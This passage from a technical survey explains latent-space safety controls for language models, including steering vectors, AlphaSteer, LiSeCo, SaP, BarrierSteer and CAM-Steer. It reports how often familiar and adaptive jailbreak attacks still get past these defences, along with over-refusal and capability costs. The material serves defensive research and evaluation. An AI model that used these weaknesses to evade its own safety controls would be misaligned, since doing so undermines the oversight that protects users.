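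Steering can also work on average but fail on individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun and colleagues tested seven ways of writing the training prompts. Every resulting set of vectors moved the average in the intended direction, but between 29% and 43% of samples moved the opposite way. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, about half did. If a vector meant to make a medical assistant more cautious were this unreliable, it would make the assistant less cautious with about a third of its patients.

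### Steering only some prompts

A vector that induces refusal does so for every prompt, including harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) proposed conditional steering in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Their method uses a second vector c to represent the kind of prompt that should trigger steering, and adds the scaled refusal vector αr only if the prompt's hidden state is similar enough to c. The condition acts as a small guardrail classifier and, like other classifiers, produces false alarms and misses. Lee, Padhi and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the threshold and other settings.

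Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the yes-or-no test with a matrix Δ that computes a different push for each prompt:

h′ = h + αΔh

The method is designed to keep Δh close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. To leave harmless prompts nearly unchanged, it uses a matrix H whose columns are the hidden states of about 14,000 harmless prompts. A vector x is orthogonal to all of these states if xᵀH = 0, and the set of all such vectors is the left null space of H.

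The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero span this null space. The reason is that xᵀHHᵀx equals ‖Hᵀx‖², which is zero only if x is perpendicular to every harmless state. Let U be the matrix with these eigenvectors as its columns, and let P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a state by P keeps only the part of it that lies in the null space. A harmless state has no such part, so

PH = U(UᵀH) = 0

Sheng and colleagues then set Δ = MP. For any matrix M, the push on a harmless state h is M(Ph) = M0 = 0. They can therefore choose M to meet the second property, and they fit it by regression so that MPh comes close to r for states h from 2,000 harmful prompts.

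Harmless states vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. For the harmless training prompts, the average of ‖Ph‖² is then the sum of those small eigenvalues divided by the number of prompts. This average is small but not zero, so harmless prompts stay nearly unchanged.

The derivation covers only harmless prompts that resemble the training set. An unusual harmless prompt may have a large component in the supposed null space, in which case steering pushes the model towards refusal. To test this, Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the harmless training prompts. Scores on mathematics problems then fell by at most four percentage points across three models.

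The main test applied seven kinds of attack, none of which appeared in training, to 100 harmful questions. The results for Llama 3.1 8B follow.

| Method | Attack success rate | Alarming but harmless questions answered | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 52% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal direction on every prompt | 0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Conditional steering | 19% | 90.0% | 0% |
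| AlphaSteer | 8% | 91.2% | 84% |

With AlphaSteer, the attack success rate was below 3% on the other two models. Conditional steering scored zero because it misclassified mathematics problems as harmful prompts. Since the method is so sensitive to its settings, and a competing team chose them here, better tuning would probably improve its results.

AlphaSteer is also sensitive to one of its settings, α. In another test, one kind of attack succeeded 98% of the time at α = 0.4, 51% at 0.45 and 1% at 0.5. A hospital that chose the lowest α that stopped familiar attacks could be almost unprotected against a new one.

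### Imitating what a prompt does

An instruction in the prompt also changes the hidden states of the response. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change by running the same response through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting the states. The instruction changed some tokens' states a lot and others hardly at all, whereas the standard steering method shifts every token's state equally.

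They therefore let the strength depend on the token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b form a small probe that sets the steering strength. Training adjusts all three so that the steered states match those the instruction produces.

The main test steered models towards three undesirable traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trait scores were measured out of 100, at the same coherence as prompting.

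| | Same strength for every token | Strength set per token |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 50.1 | 74.7 |
| All layers | 91.3 | 96.4 |

Prompting scored 95.7, while steering one layer with the plain difference of means scored only 30.2. Setting the steering strength per token helped a lot in a single layer, but steering every layer helped more. When all layers were steered, per-token strength did slightly worse than constant strength on one of the three models.

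On Gemma 2 9B, the best steering method satisfied 71.9% of formatting instructions, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, and a single direction for "use sections" cannot specify how many. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, satisfying up to 93.1% of the instructions. A hospital could therefore put a patient's maximum dose in the prompt and use steering to reinforce general caution.

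### Correcting only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues also vary the push by token, but they use a fixed rule. A probe on the honest and dishonest examples supplies a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m. For each token, the software computes the position ρ = h · v̂. If ρ is at or above m, it leaves the state alone. Otherwise it applies one of two corrections:

target: h′ = h + (s − ρ) v̂

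mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) v̂

The target rule moves the state to a position s that is typical of honest text, so it resembles the methods that enforce a permitted region. The mirror rule, with α = 1, reflects the state across the boundary m. Suppose m = 0 and s = 3. A state at −2 moves to 3 under the target rule and to 2 under the mirror rule. A state at −0.1 moves to 3 under the target rule but to 0.1 under the mirror rule, so the mirror rule disturbs borderline tokens much less.

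In the tests, a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes or to dismiss users' feelings. The mirror rule, the target rule and a fixed vector each restored most of the lost honesty and compassion. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. The mirror rule preserved ability best and caused the least repetition. The target rule did nearly as well, except that using it to steer for honesty made Llama less capable. The hidden states of neutral text often fell below the honesty boundary, so the software kept correcting text that had nothing to do with honesty.

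The same honesty direction also worked on problems it was not built for. On MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure, the target rule raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror rule raised it to 75.5%. Herbster and colleagues also tested a copy of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had lowered its honesty score to 46.2%. The direction from the original model raised that score to 79.4% with the target rule. If the result holds for other models and traits, a steering direction may still work after fine-tuning that undoes trained refusals.

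### What a hospital would gain and need

Latent steering needs no change to the model's weights. Sheng and colleagues computed AlphaSteer's matrices in 90 seconds, whereas fine-tuning the same model to refuse took 20 minutes on the same data. An operator can raise, lower or switch off the steering at any time, or use different strengths in different wards.

Steering also adds very little delay. A hidden state in an eight-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 numbers, so adding a fixed vector takes about 4,000 additions per token in each steered layer. AlphaSteer's matrix takes about 17 million multiplications per token in each steered layer, which is about 0.2% of the roughly eight billion the model already performs.

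The first barrier is access to the hidden states. A hospital would need an open-weight model or a provider that offers steering as a service.

A second problem is that a direction rarely affects only one trait. Herbster and colleagues cite a benchmark, SteeringSafety, in which changing the intended trait often changed other behaviours too. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single vector can combine helpful and harmful changes. In a test on yes-or-no questions, shifting all 128 numbers in one attention head of Llama 2 7B raised accuracy from 70.5% to 71.6%. Shifting a single well-chosen number raised it to 74.5%, and shifting some of the others lowered it. The paper's method, AUSteer, therefore changes at most 100 numbers, chosen because they are consistently higher, or consistently lower, in good examples than in matched bad ones. Averaged over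 five reasoning and mathematics tasks, it raised the same model's accuracy from 56.0% to 61.3%, while contrastive activation addition, which changed 4,096 numbers, reached 58.5%.

The side effects of a steering vector are hard for a hospital to find in advance. A vector that makes the assistant more compassionate might also make it more likely to agree with a patient who wants a higher dose, and a test of compassion would not reveal that. The vector's adjustable strength makes testing harder still, because safety tests at one strength are weak evidence about safety at another.

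## Keeping hidden states inside a permitted region

A steering vector pushes hidden states in one direction, and the operator can tell only from the generated text whether the push was too weak or too strong. Latent control instead defines a region of acceptable states. The software changes a state only if it lies outside the region, and only as much as needed to bring it inside.

### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

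LiSeCo, the method by Cheng and Amo Alonso, defines the region with a linear probe at each layer. The probe turns a hidden state x into a score ν(Wᵀx), such as the probability that the text is toxic. The operator chooses the lowest and highest acceptable scores, p_min and p_max, and the software looks for the smallest change θ that brings the score into that range:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to p_min ≤ ν(Wᵀ(x + θ)) ≤ p_max

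Keeping θ small is meant to protect the quality of the text, since a state close to the original should lead to similar words.

The problem has an exact solution. Any change can be split into a part along W and a part v perpendicular to it, so θ = cW + v with Wᵀv = 0. The part v leaves the score alone and only makes θ longer, so the best choice is v = 0. If the score is too high, the smallest sufficient c brings it exactly to the upper limit:

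Wᵀx + c‖W‖² = ν⁻¹(p_max)

Solving for c gives

θ = [ (ν⁻¹(p_max) − Wᵀx) / ‖W‖² ] W

If the score is too low, p_min replaces p_max. If the score is already in the range, θ = 0.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the probe's weights are W = (3, 4), and the operator allows a toxicity probability of at most 0.1. For a logistic probe, ν⁻¹(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the weighted sum Wᵀx may be at most ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.197. The state (1, 0.5) has a weighted sum of 5, which means a probability of about 0.993. Then

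c = (−2.197 − 5) / 25 ≈ −0.288

and θ ≈ (−0.86, −1.15). The new state is about (0.14, −0.65), and its weighted sum is −2.197, exactly on the limit. The state (−1, 0) has a weighted sum of −3 and a probability of about 0.047, so the software leaves it alone.

The target rule of Herbster and colleagues has the same form, but it moves a state to a position typical of good text, whereas LiSeCo moves it only as far as the edge of the permitted region. Cheng and Amo Alonso also solve the reverse problem of minimizing the score for a fixed size of change. The solution moves every state the same distance in the same direction, which is ordinary fixed-direction steering.

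LiSeCo chooses θ separately at each layer. Because a change at one layer affects all the later ones, finding the smallest total change would require choosing every θ together, which would mean computing gradients through the whole model at every token. Choosing them separately may make the total change larger than necessary, but every controlled state still ends up in its region, and each layer needs only a weighted sum and a vector addition.

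### What happens to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They controlled every layer from about the eighth onwards, because the probes were less accurate in the earliest layers.

| Task | Texts for fitting and checking the probes | Probe accuracy, middle layers | Test prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce toxicity | 30,000 online comments | About 90% | 160 to 186 |
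| Reduce negative sentiment | 30,000 reviews and tweets | Above 80% | 500 |
| Switch from English to Spanish | 2,010 sentences | Nearly 100% | 200 |

Each test prompt was the first ten words of a text from the same datasets. For toxicity and sentiment, half the prompts were ones that the unmodified model had continued in a toxic or negative way.

The probe scores of the controlled states fell within the chosen range, as the formula requires, but the generated text matched that range less closely. Lowering the permitted toxicity score steadily reduced the share of toxic responses, but even the strictest range did not eliminate them. The same was true of negative sentiment. Only the choice of language could be controlled over the full range. Perplexity stayed close to that of the unmodified model, and LiSeCo changed little in responses that would have been harmless anyway. Activation addition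 and prompting both made such responses less fluent.

When the software controlled only one middle layer of Llama, a language classifier gave the output an average probability of 0.783 of being Spanish. Controlling the later two-thirds of the layers raised this to 0.987. Controlling every layer brought no further gain and nearly doubled perplexity, from 11.0 to 21.5.

The harder test used kinds of text that the probes were not trained on, with 100 English prompts of each kind. The table shows the average probability that the output was Spanish.

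| Kind of text | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Gemma often produced French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. LiSeCo's latent guarantee still held, because its formula keeps any hidden state in the permitted region, whatever text produced it. But the probes had learned only to tell Spanish from English, and such a probe may well classify Portuguese as Spanish.

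Gemma also took several tokens to change language. Cheng and Amo Alonso observed more generally that LiSeCo works less well when the prompt already has the unwanted attribute, and they recommend using it to prevent a problem rather than to correct one. This is a drawback for a hospital, since patients in distress often write text that the assistant should not continue.

### Regions with several boundaries

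One linear probe divides the latent space with a single flat boundary. Harmful text comes in many kinds, and one boundary may not separate all of them from safe text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, therefore use several boundaries at once. Their method, SaP (for "Safety Polytope"), encodes a hidden state h as a new vector z and calls it safe if

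φ_kᵀ z ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K

Each inequality defines one side of a polytope, a region with flat sides. A state counts as safe if it satisfies all K inequalities and unsafe if it breaks any of them. Training requires only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and it pushes safe examples inside every side and each unsafe example outside at least one. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes a further training term that spreads the task of excluding unsafe examples more evenly over the sides. Chen and colleagues found that different sides came to detect different kinds of harm, even though the labels did not specify the kind.

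SaP corrects an unsafe state by searching for the nearest state inside the polytope. Because the encoder is nonlinear, SaP has no simple formula like LiSeCo's for finding that state. The software instead takes a limited number of gradient steps that reduce the violations while keeping the state close to the original. It may stop before the state enters the polytope, so in practice SaP steers states towards the polytope without guaranteeing that they reach it.

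The flat sides also seem to reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with an ordinary neural classifier of the same size. On Llama 2 7B, the polytope classified 91.2% of test examples correctly and the ordinary classifier 97.3%. The gap was smaller on Ministral 8B (90.8% versus 92.9%) and Qwen2 1.5B (84.0% versus 87.6%).

BarrierSteer, by Tran and colleagues, replaces the flat sides with curved ones. Each boundary is a small neural network b_k(h), trained to be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The standard version has four such networks, which total 23.6 million parameters for Qwen2 1.5B. This is slightly fewer than SaP's 25.7 million, so any advantage over SaP does not come from having more parameters.

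The training labels are as crude as those for Anthropic's probe. A classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe, and every token's hidden state gets the same label as the response. Responses to prompts built from 320 harmful requests yield about 2.75 million labelled states per model.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers use control barrier functions to keep robots and other moving systems within safe limits. A barrier function b is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must keep

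(rate of change of b) ≥ −αb

Far inside the region, b is large, so the system can move towards the boundary quickly. The allowed speed falls as it gets closer, and on the boundary b must not decrease. Outside the region, the right-hand side is positive, so b must increase. The number α sets how strongly the controller reacts to a violation.

BarrierSteer treats the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer as a moving system. Its velocity at token t is the difference between the current state and the previous one, u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}. If the current state is outside the region, the software looks for the closest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition:

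minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t)ᵀu + αb_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k

The corrected state is h′ = h_{t−1} + u. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The gradient ∇b_k replaces the curved boundary with a flat one near the current state. With a single barrier, the argument used for LiSeCo then gives an exact answer:

u = u₀ + [ max(0, −αb − ∇bᵀu₀) / ‖∇b‖² ] ∇b

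The probe from the earlier example can serve as a barrier if b(h) = −2.197 − Wᵀh, which is positive when the toxicity probability is below 0.1. For a linear barrier, whenever a correction is needed, the formula simplifies to

b(h′) = b(h_{t−1}) − αb(h_t)

The state (1, 0.5) has b ≈ −7.2. If the previous token's state was (−1, 0), with b ≈ 0.8, then α = 0.1 gives b(h′) ≈ 0.8 + 0.72 = 1.52, which is inside the region. But if the previous state had b = −4, the corrected state has b ≈ −4 + 0.72 = −3.28 and is still outside, whereas LiSeCo would have moved it to the boundary at once.

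The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Tran and colleagues prove that, if their local model of the hidden states is accurate, a state inside the region stays inside, and any violation shrinks in one step to at most e^(−α) times its previous size, a reduction of at least about 1% at α = 0.01 and 10% at α = 0.1.

### Merging the constraints

Solving the quadratic program with many barriers takes time, so BarrierSteer normally merges them into one:

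B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + … + e^(−κb_K) )

This log-sum-exp rule smoothly approximates the smallest b_k. The sum is larger than its largest term, so B is always below the smallest barrier. If B is at least zero, every constraint holds. For barriers of 1 and 2, B is about 0.69 with κ = 1 and almost exactly 1 with κ = 10.

To test merging, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence, and applied them to Qwen2 1.5B. They used 1,120 prompts that had not appeared in training.

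| Method | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 22.77% |
| One barrier at a time, average | 4.74% |
| The two most violated barriers | 10.60% |
| All 14, full quadratic program | 1.82% |
| All 14, log-sum-exp with κ = 0.01 | 0.86% |

A hospital could use this to add a barrier for a new kind of harm without retraining the others. However, the best result depends on an odd setting, κ = 0.01. With 14 barriers, the merged barrier B is at most their average minus ln(14)/κ, which is about 264 at this setting, so a state counts as safe under B only if the 14 values average at least 264. Few states are likely to qualify, because training stops rewarding increases in a barrier's value on safe states once that value reaches zero. The software therefore pushes the states it corrects as if they were far outside the region.

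Part of the improvement may come from this harder push. At κ = 50, where B is close to the smallest barrier, the harmful share was 7.59%, worse than the average for one barrier. The full quadratic program does not have this distortion, so its 1.82% is better evidence that combining barriers helps. The results of this test do not include over-refusal or accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they do not show whether the improvement made either worse.

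### Speed and safety compared with SaP

Merging makes BarrierSteer faster. On Qwen2 1.5B, correcting one token took 2.40 milliseconds with the merged barrier and 33.8 with the full quadratic program. SaP took 140 milliseconds with one gradient step and 191 with 100. The extra 99 steps added only 51 milliseconds, so most of SaP's delay seems to be overhead that better software might reduce.

These times cover only tokens that needed correction. Answering one whole set of harmful prompts took 35.3 seconds with the unmodified model, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP.

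For the main safety test, Tran and colleagues trained on 320 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench and tested on 80 others. They used nine kinds of attack in both training and testing, and a tenth, which adapts to the defended model, only in testing. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that look alarming.

| Model | Version | Success, nine attacks | Success, adaptive attack | Over-refusal | School mathematics |
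|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Unmodified | 19.5% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 74.2% |
| | SaP | 8.0% | 67.3% | 33.3% | 73.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 53.0% | 32.0% | 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | Unmodified | 51.2% | 74.0% | 20.4% | 64.2% |
| | SaP | 23.9% | 70.0% | 15.6% | 64.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Unmodified | 6.1% | 72.0% | 41.6% | 20.9% |
| | SaP | 6.9% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 20.9% |
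| | BarrierSteer | 1.3% | 1.6% | 43.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Unmodified | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 24.94% |
| | SaP | 5.4% | 63.3% | 29.5% | 12.63% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 12.95% |

BarrierSteer did far better than SaP against familiar attacks on every model. This advantage evidently comes from the direction and size of each correction as well as the ability to detect harm. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed direction, familiar attacks still succeeded 12.5% to 18.2% of the time.

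As in the tests of value-filtered decoding, however, the same model labelled the training responses and judged the test responses.

The adaptive attack is a better guide to what a determined adversary could do. On Gemma, it still succeeded 53% of the time at the most effective of seven correction strengths, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. At the other six strengths, it succeeded between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 70% on the unmodified model. If stronger correction does not help, the most likely explanation is that the barriers classified many of the harmful states as safe, so the software never corrected them.

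Tran and colleagues say their main results use a strength of α = 0.01, but their detailed results show that this is true only for Qwen2. The figures for the other three models match α = 0.1. A developer who used 0.01 on Ministral should expect the adaptive attack to succeed about 61% of the time, not 20%.

Qwen2's mathematics score fell from 24.94% to 12.95% with BarrierSteer, but steering may not be the cause. SaP and two fixed-direction methods scored about the same, and so did BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength. Something common to these tests, such as how the steering software ran the model, could account for most of the loss.

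### More safety, more refusals

Raising α makes the correction stronger. On Qwen2 1.5B this mostly stopped the adaptive attack, but at a high price.

| Strength α | Success, nine attacks | Success, adaptive attack | Over-refusal | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.89% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
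| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Raising the setting from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the adaptive attack's success rate and doubled over-refusal. At full strength, the model refused three in four harmless prompts and its general-knowledge score fell by a third. The familiar attacks almost always failed even at the weakest setting. As with AlphaSteer, a developer who tested only those attacks would choose too weak a setting.

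Other models responded differently to α. On Ministral 8B, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased over-refusal from 21% to 68% and cut the mathematics score from 63% to 10%. On Llama 2 7B, over-refusal reached only 49% even at α = 1. A hospital that replaces its model therefore can't keep the old setting and needs to repeat all the tests.

### Several harms in one prompt

A prompt can combine several kinds of harm, and correcting for one may leave the others. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example that combines self-harm and violence. For that prompt, two existing steering methods produced responses that opened with crisis support but then gave dangerous details.

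Their method, CAM-Steer, has no permitted region. It stores the average safe state and the average unsafe state for each kind of harm, along with the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. When a prompt arrives, the software compares its hidden state with each pair of averages and computes a risk score w_k between 0 and 1. It then adds the directions together, weighted by these scores, and rotates the state towards the result:

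h′ = ‖h‖ · (z cos θ + d sin θ)

Here z is the original state and d is the part of the combined direction perpendicular to z, both scaled to length 1. The rotation changes the state's direction but not its length, so it avoids the oversized states that adding a large vector can produce.

The angle θ is the highest risk score times a weighted average of the maximum angles for each kind of harm. Suppose self-harm has a score of 0.8 and a maximum of 20°, and violence has 0.4 and 10°. The weighted average is (0.8 × 20 + 0.4 × 10) / 1.2 ≈ 16.7°, so the state turns by 0.8 × 16.7 ≈ 13.3°.

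On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful prompts that did not get an unsafe response rose from 72.4% to 92.7% across seven kinds of harm. The best competing method, contrastive activation addition, reached 87.1% but refused more harmless prompts. Replacing the rotation with ordinary vector addition lowered the share by 9.2 percentage points.

The evidence on combined harms is more limited. On 628 prompts that each involved two to five kinds of harm, CAM-Steer raised the same measure for Qwen3 8B from 83.3% to 88.9%. SafeSteer reached 87.3% when testers specified which kinds of harm were present. The difference between the two methods is ten prompts and could be due to chance. However, CAM-Steer had to identify the kinds of harm itself, as any deployed system must.

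Because CAM-Steer adjusts only the last token of the prompt, it adds no measurable delay, but it also does not check the hidden states again while the model writes. Wang and colleagues state that their method does not completely guarantee safety and may fail on new kinds of harmful prompts.

### Where the guarantee stops

LiSeCo proves something about the probe's score of a hidden state. To extend the proof to the text, Cheng and Amo Alonso need the probe to satisfy

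f_t(x) = a( l_T ∘ l_{T−1} ∘ … ∘ l_{t+1}(x) ) for every state x

Here f_t is the probe at layer t, the functions l are the remaining layers, and a is the scorer that rates the finished text. The probe must give each state the same score that a will give the resulting text. If it did so for every state the model can reach, with or without a correction, permitted states would always lead to permitted text.

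LiSeCo's toxicity probes misclassified about one text in ten, even on the kind of text they were trained on. Corrected states are harder to judge because LiSeCo moves them to positions that ordinary text may never produce. In the worked example, the probe gives the new state (0.14, −0.65) a toxicity probability of exactly 0.1. But the probe was trained on the states of real texts, and that training doesn't show what the later layers will do with an artificial state.

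The equation also treats the text as the result of one hidden state, but the later layers use the states of earlier tokens too. LiSeCo corrects the state from which the model predicts the next token, so the later layers can still pick up a harmful request from the rest of the prompt. The software then samples one token from the resulting probabilities, and the response continues for hundreds more.

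The permitted region is another limitation. A threshold of 0.1 accepts states to which the probe assigns up to a 10% probability of belonging to toxic text, and LiSeCo moves every corrected state exactly to that threshold. Lowering the threshold helps, and Cheng and Amo Alonso got their best results at 0.005, but a lower threshold cannot correct the probe's mistakes.

BarrierSteer has the same problems and also relies on the assumption that hidden states move smoothly from one token to the next. Tran and colleagues state that their theorem gives no worst-case guarantee about the text. In the Gemma results, the adaptive attack elicited harmful text about half the time even though the barrier condition was in force.

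### Measuring control over the text

A developer can also test control by looking at the text itself. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues estimate which outputs a user can reach from different starting texts. Their experiments controlled the model through prompts, but the theory allows any adjustable input, including changes to hidden states. A tester could therefore vary LiSeCo's permitted range, generate responses and score them, without assuming anything about the probe.

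Requiring every possible starting text to reach an output is too strict to test by sampling, so *GenCtrl* tolerates a share s of starting texts that fail. The number of starting texts the tester needs is

k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − s)

where ε limits the error in the estimated set of outputs and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. With s = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 57 starting texts. The tester also has to sample enough responses from each one. For two outcomes, safe and unsafe, ignoring anything rarer than 1% and allowing a 0.1% chance of error per starting text, the sampling bound for each text gives 757 responses. The whole test takes about 43,000 responses and has an overall confidence of about 90%.

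If a model is controllable, this means only that some setting leads to a safe response from most starting texts. A hospital also needs to know that its chosen setting does not lead to unsafe responses. It can test this with the same sampling method by fixing the setting, varying the patients' questions and checking whether any response is unsafe.

The prompting experiments also show that models can produce outputs that they can't reliably produce on request. Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen models of different sizes for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. Larger models could reach more of the range, but even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a level at random. When users told the models how far off they were, several overshot in the other direction. LiSeCo has a similar calibration problem.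 Lowering the permitted score reliably makes the text less toxic, but the score is not the share of responses that will be toxic, so an operator has to measure that share separately for each model and each kind of text.

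## How the methods compare when tested side by side

Most comparisons so far come from people who invented one of the methods being compared. Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with SaP, for instance, and Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings for comparing value-filtered decoding with other methods. Benchmarks that test several families of methods under one protocol are less likely to favor one method, but the existing ones compare only prompting, fine-tuning and latent steering. They leave out classifiers, exact decoding rules and guided decoding.

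### Prompting as the method to beat

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work. It described each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in words and gave each method up to 144 example texts, half of which expressed the concept. The method then had to make a model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The tests used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

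A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. A fluent answer that strongly expresses the concept but ignores the question therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

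Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, scored 0.602, and steering with a difference of means scored 0.322. Sparse autoencoders scored lowest of the four, at 0.191. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and the developer steers by turning one feature up. Methods that read hidden states did best at detecting a concept in a text, however, which fits the good results of probes as guardrails.

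Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results were unfair to sparse autoencoders. They labelled the features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and they chose a separate strength for each feature. With those changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the models were trained to follow instructions. A hospital has no reason to care about fairness between methods, but it should care where prompting's lead comes from, because a model trained to follow instructions may also follow those of a hostile user.

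### Side effects that the overall score misses

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Their benchmark, SteerScope, has 15 metrics, and 11 of them measure side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, formatting, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, attack success rate and false refusals. For each one they computed D_j, how much worse the controlled model did than the unmodified one, as a share of the metric's range. The composite side effect is the plain average:

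(D_1 + D_2 + … + D_11) / 11

On both models, no latent method both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and kept the composite side effect as low. The most competitive latent method was Heyman and Vandeputte's, which sets the strength for each token and was applied at every layer. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

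The next table gives changes from the unmodified model for English prompts and concepts that suit ordinary text.

| Method | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B | Overall gain, 9B | Overall gain, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Per-token steering, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
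| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

(Full fine-tuning covers 15 concepts on the larger model and 13 on the smaller one. The other rows cover 50.)

Per-token steering does best on both models by the overall score that Wu and colleagues introduced. The argument against it is based on metrics that this score leaves out. It loses about 10 percentage points in relevance and about 5 in fluency. If these losses were similar in the full test, the other nine metrics must have worsened by about 13 points on average to produce a composite of 0.12.

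Prompts also have side effects. The one-line prompt told the model to bring in the concept even if it had nothing to do with the question. The model did so, and the relevance score of its answers fell by a quarter of the scale's range.

I think the fine-tuning rows are weak evidence about safety training, because LoRA was trained on only 72 positive examples per concept, far fewer than a developer would use for preference training. When Yang and colleagues cut the data to 24 labelled texts, positive and negative, LoRA's overall gain on the larger model was only 0.09.

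Some methods that had done well in their inventors' tests had no effect here. AUSteer, which had beaten contrastive activation addition on reasoning tasks, was indistinguishable from steering in a random direction. Either its advantage does not carry over to this task, or Yang and colleagues ran it with unsuitable settings.

The composite score gives a wrong answer in mathematics the same weight as a successful attack, and an improvement on one metric can offset a loss on another. To check whether the choice of weights affected the results, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When they drew evenly from all possible sets, in at least 99.8% of draws no other method beat prompting on both concept and side effects. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. An operator who cares about only one or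 two side effects might therefore find a better method than prompting.

The ratings are rough. To check them, Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 texts. The correlation was 0.57 between one person and another and 0.58 between the language-model judge and the people. So the judge's ratings are about as good as a person's, but people agree only moderately about such texts. That is good enough to rank methods over thousands of answers, provided the judge's ratings are not biased towards one method's style.

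Side effects also grew when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On Gemma 2 2B, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 with difference-of-means steering and from 0.11 to 0.20 with prompting. The target concept usually appeared as strongly as before, so a hospital that checked only for the behaviour it wanted would not notice that its Spanish-speaking patients were getting worse answers.

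### Broad goals and exact words

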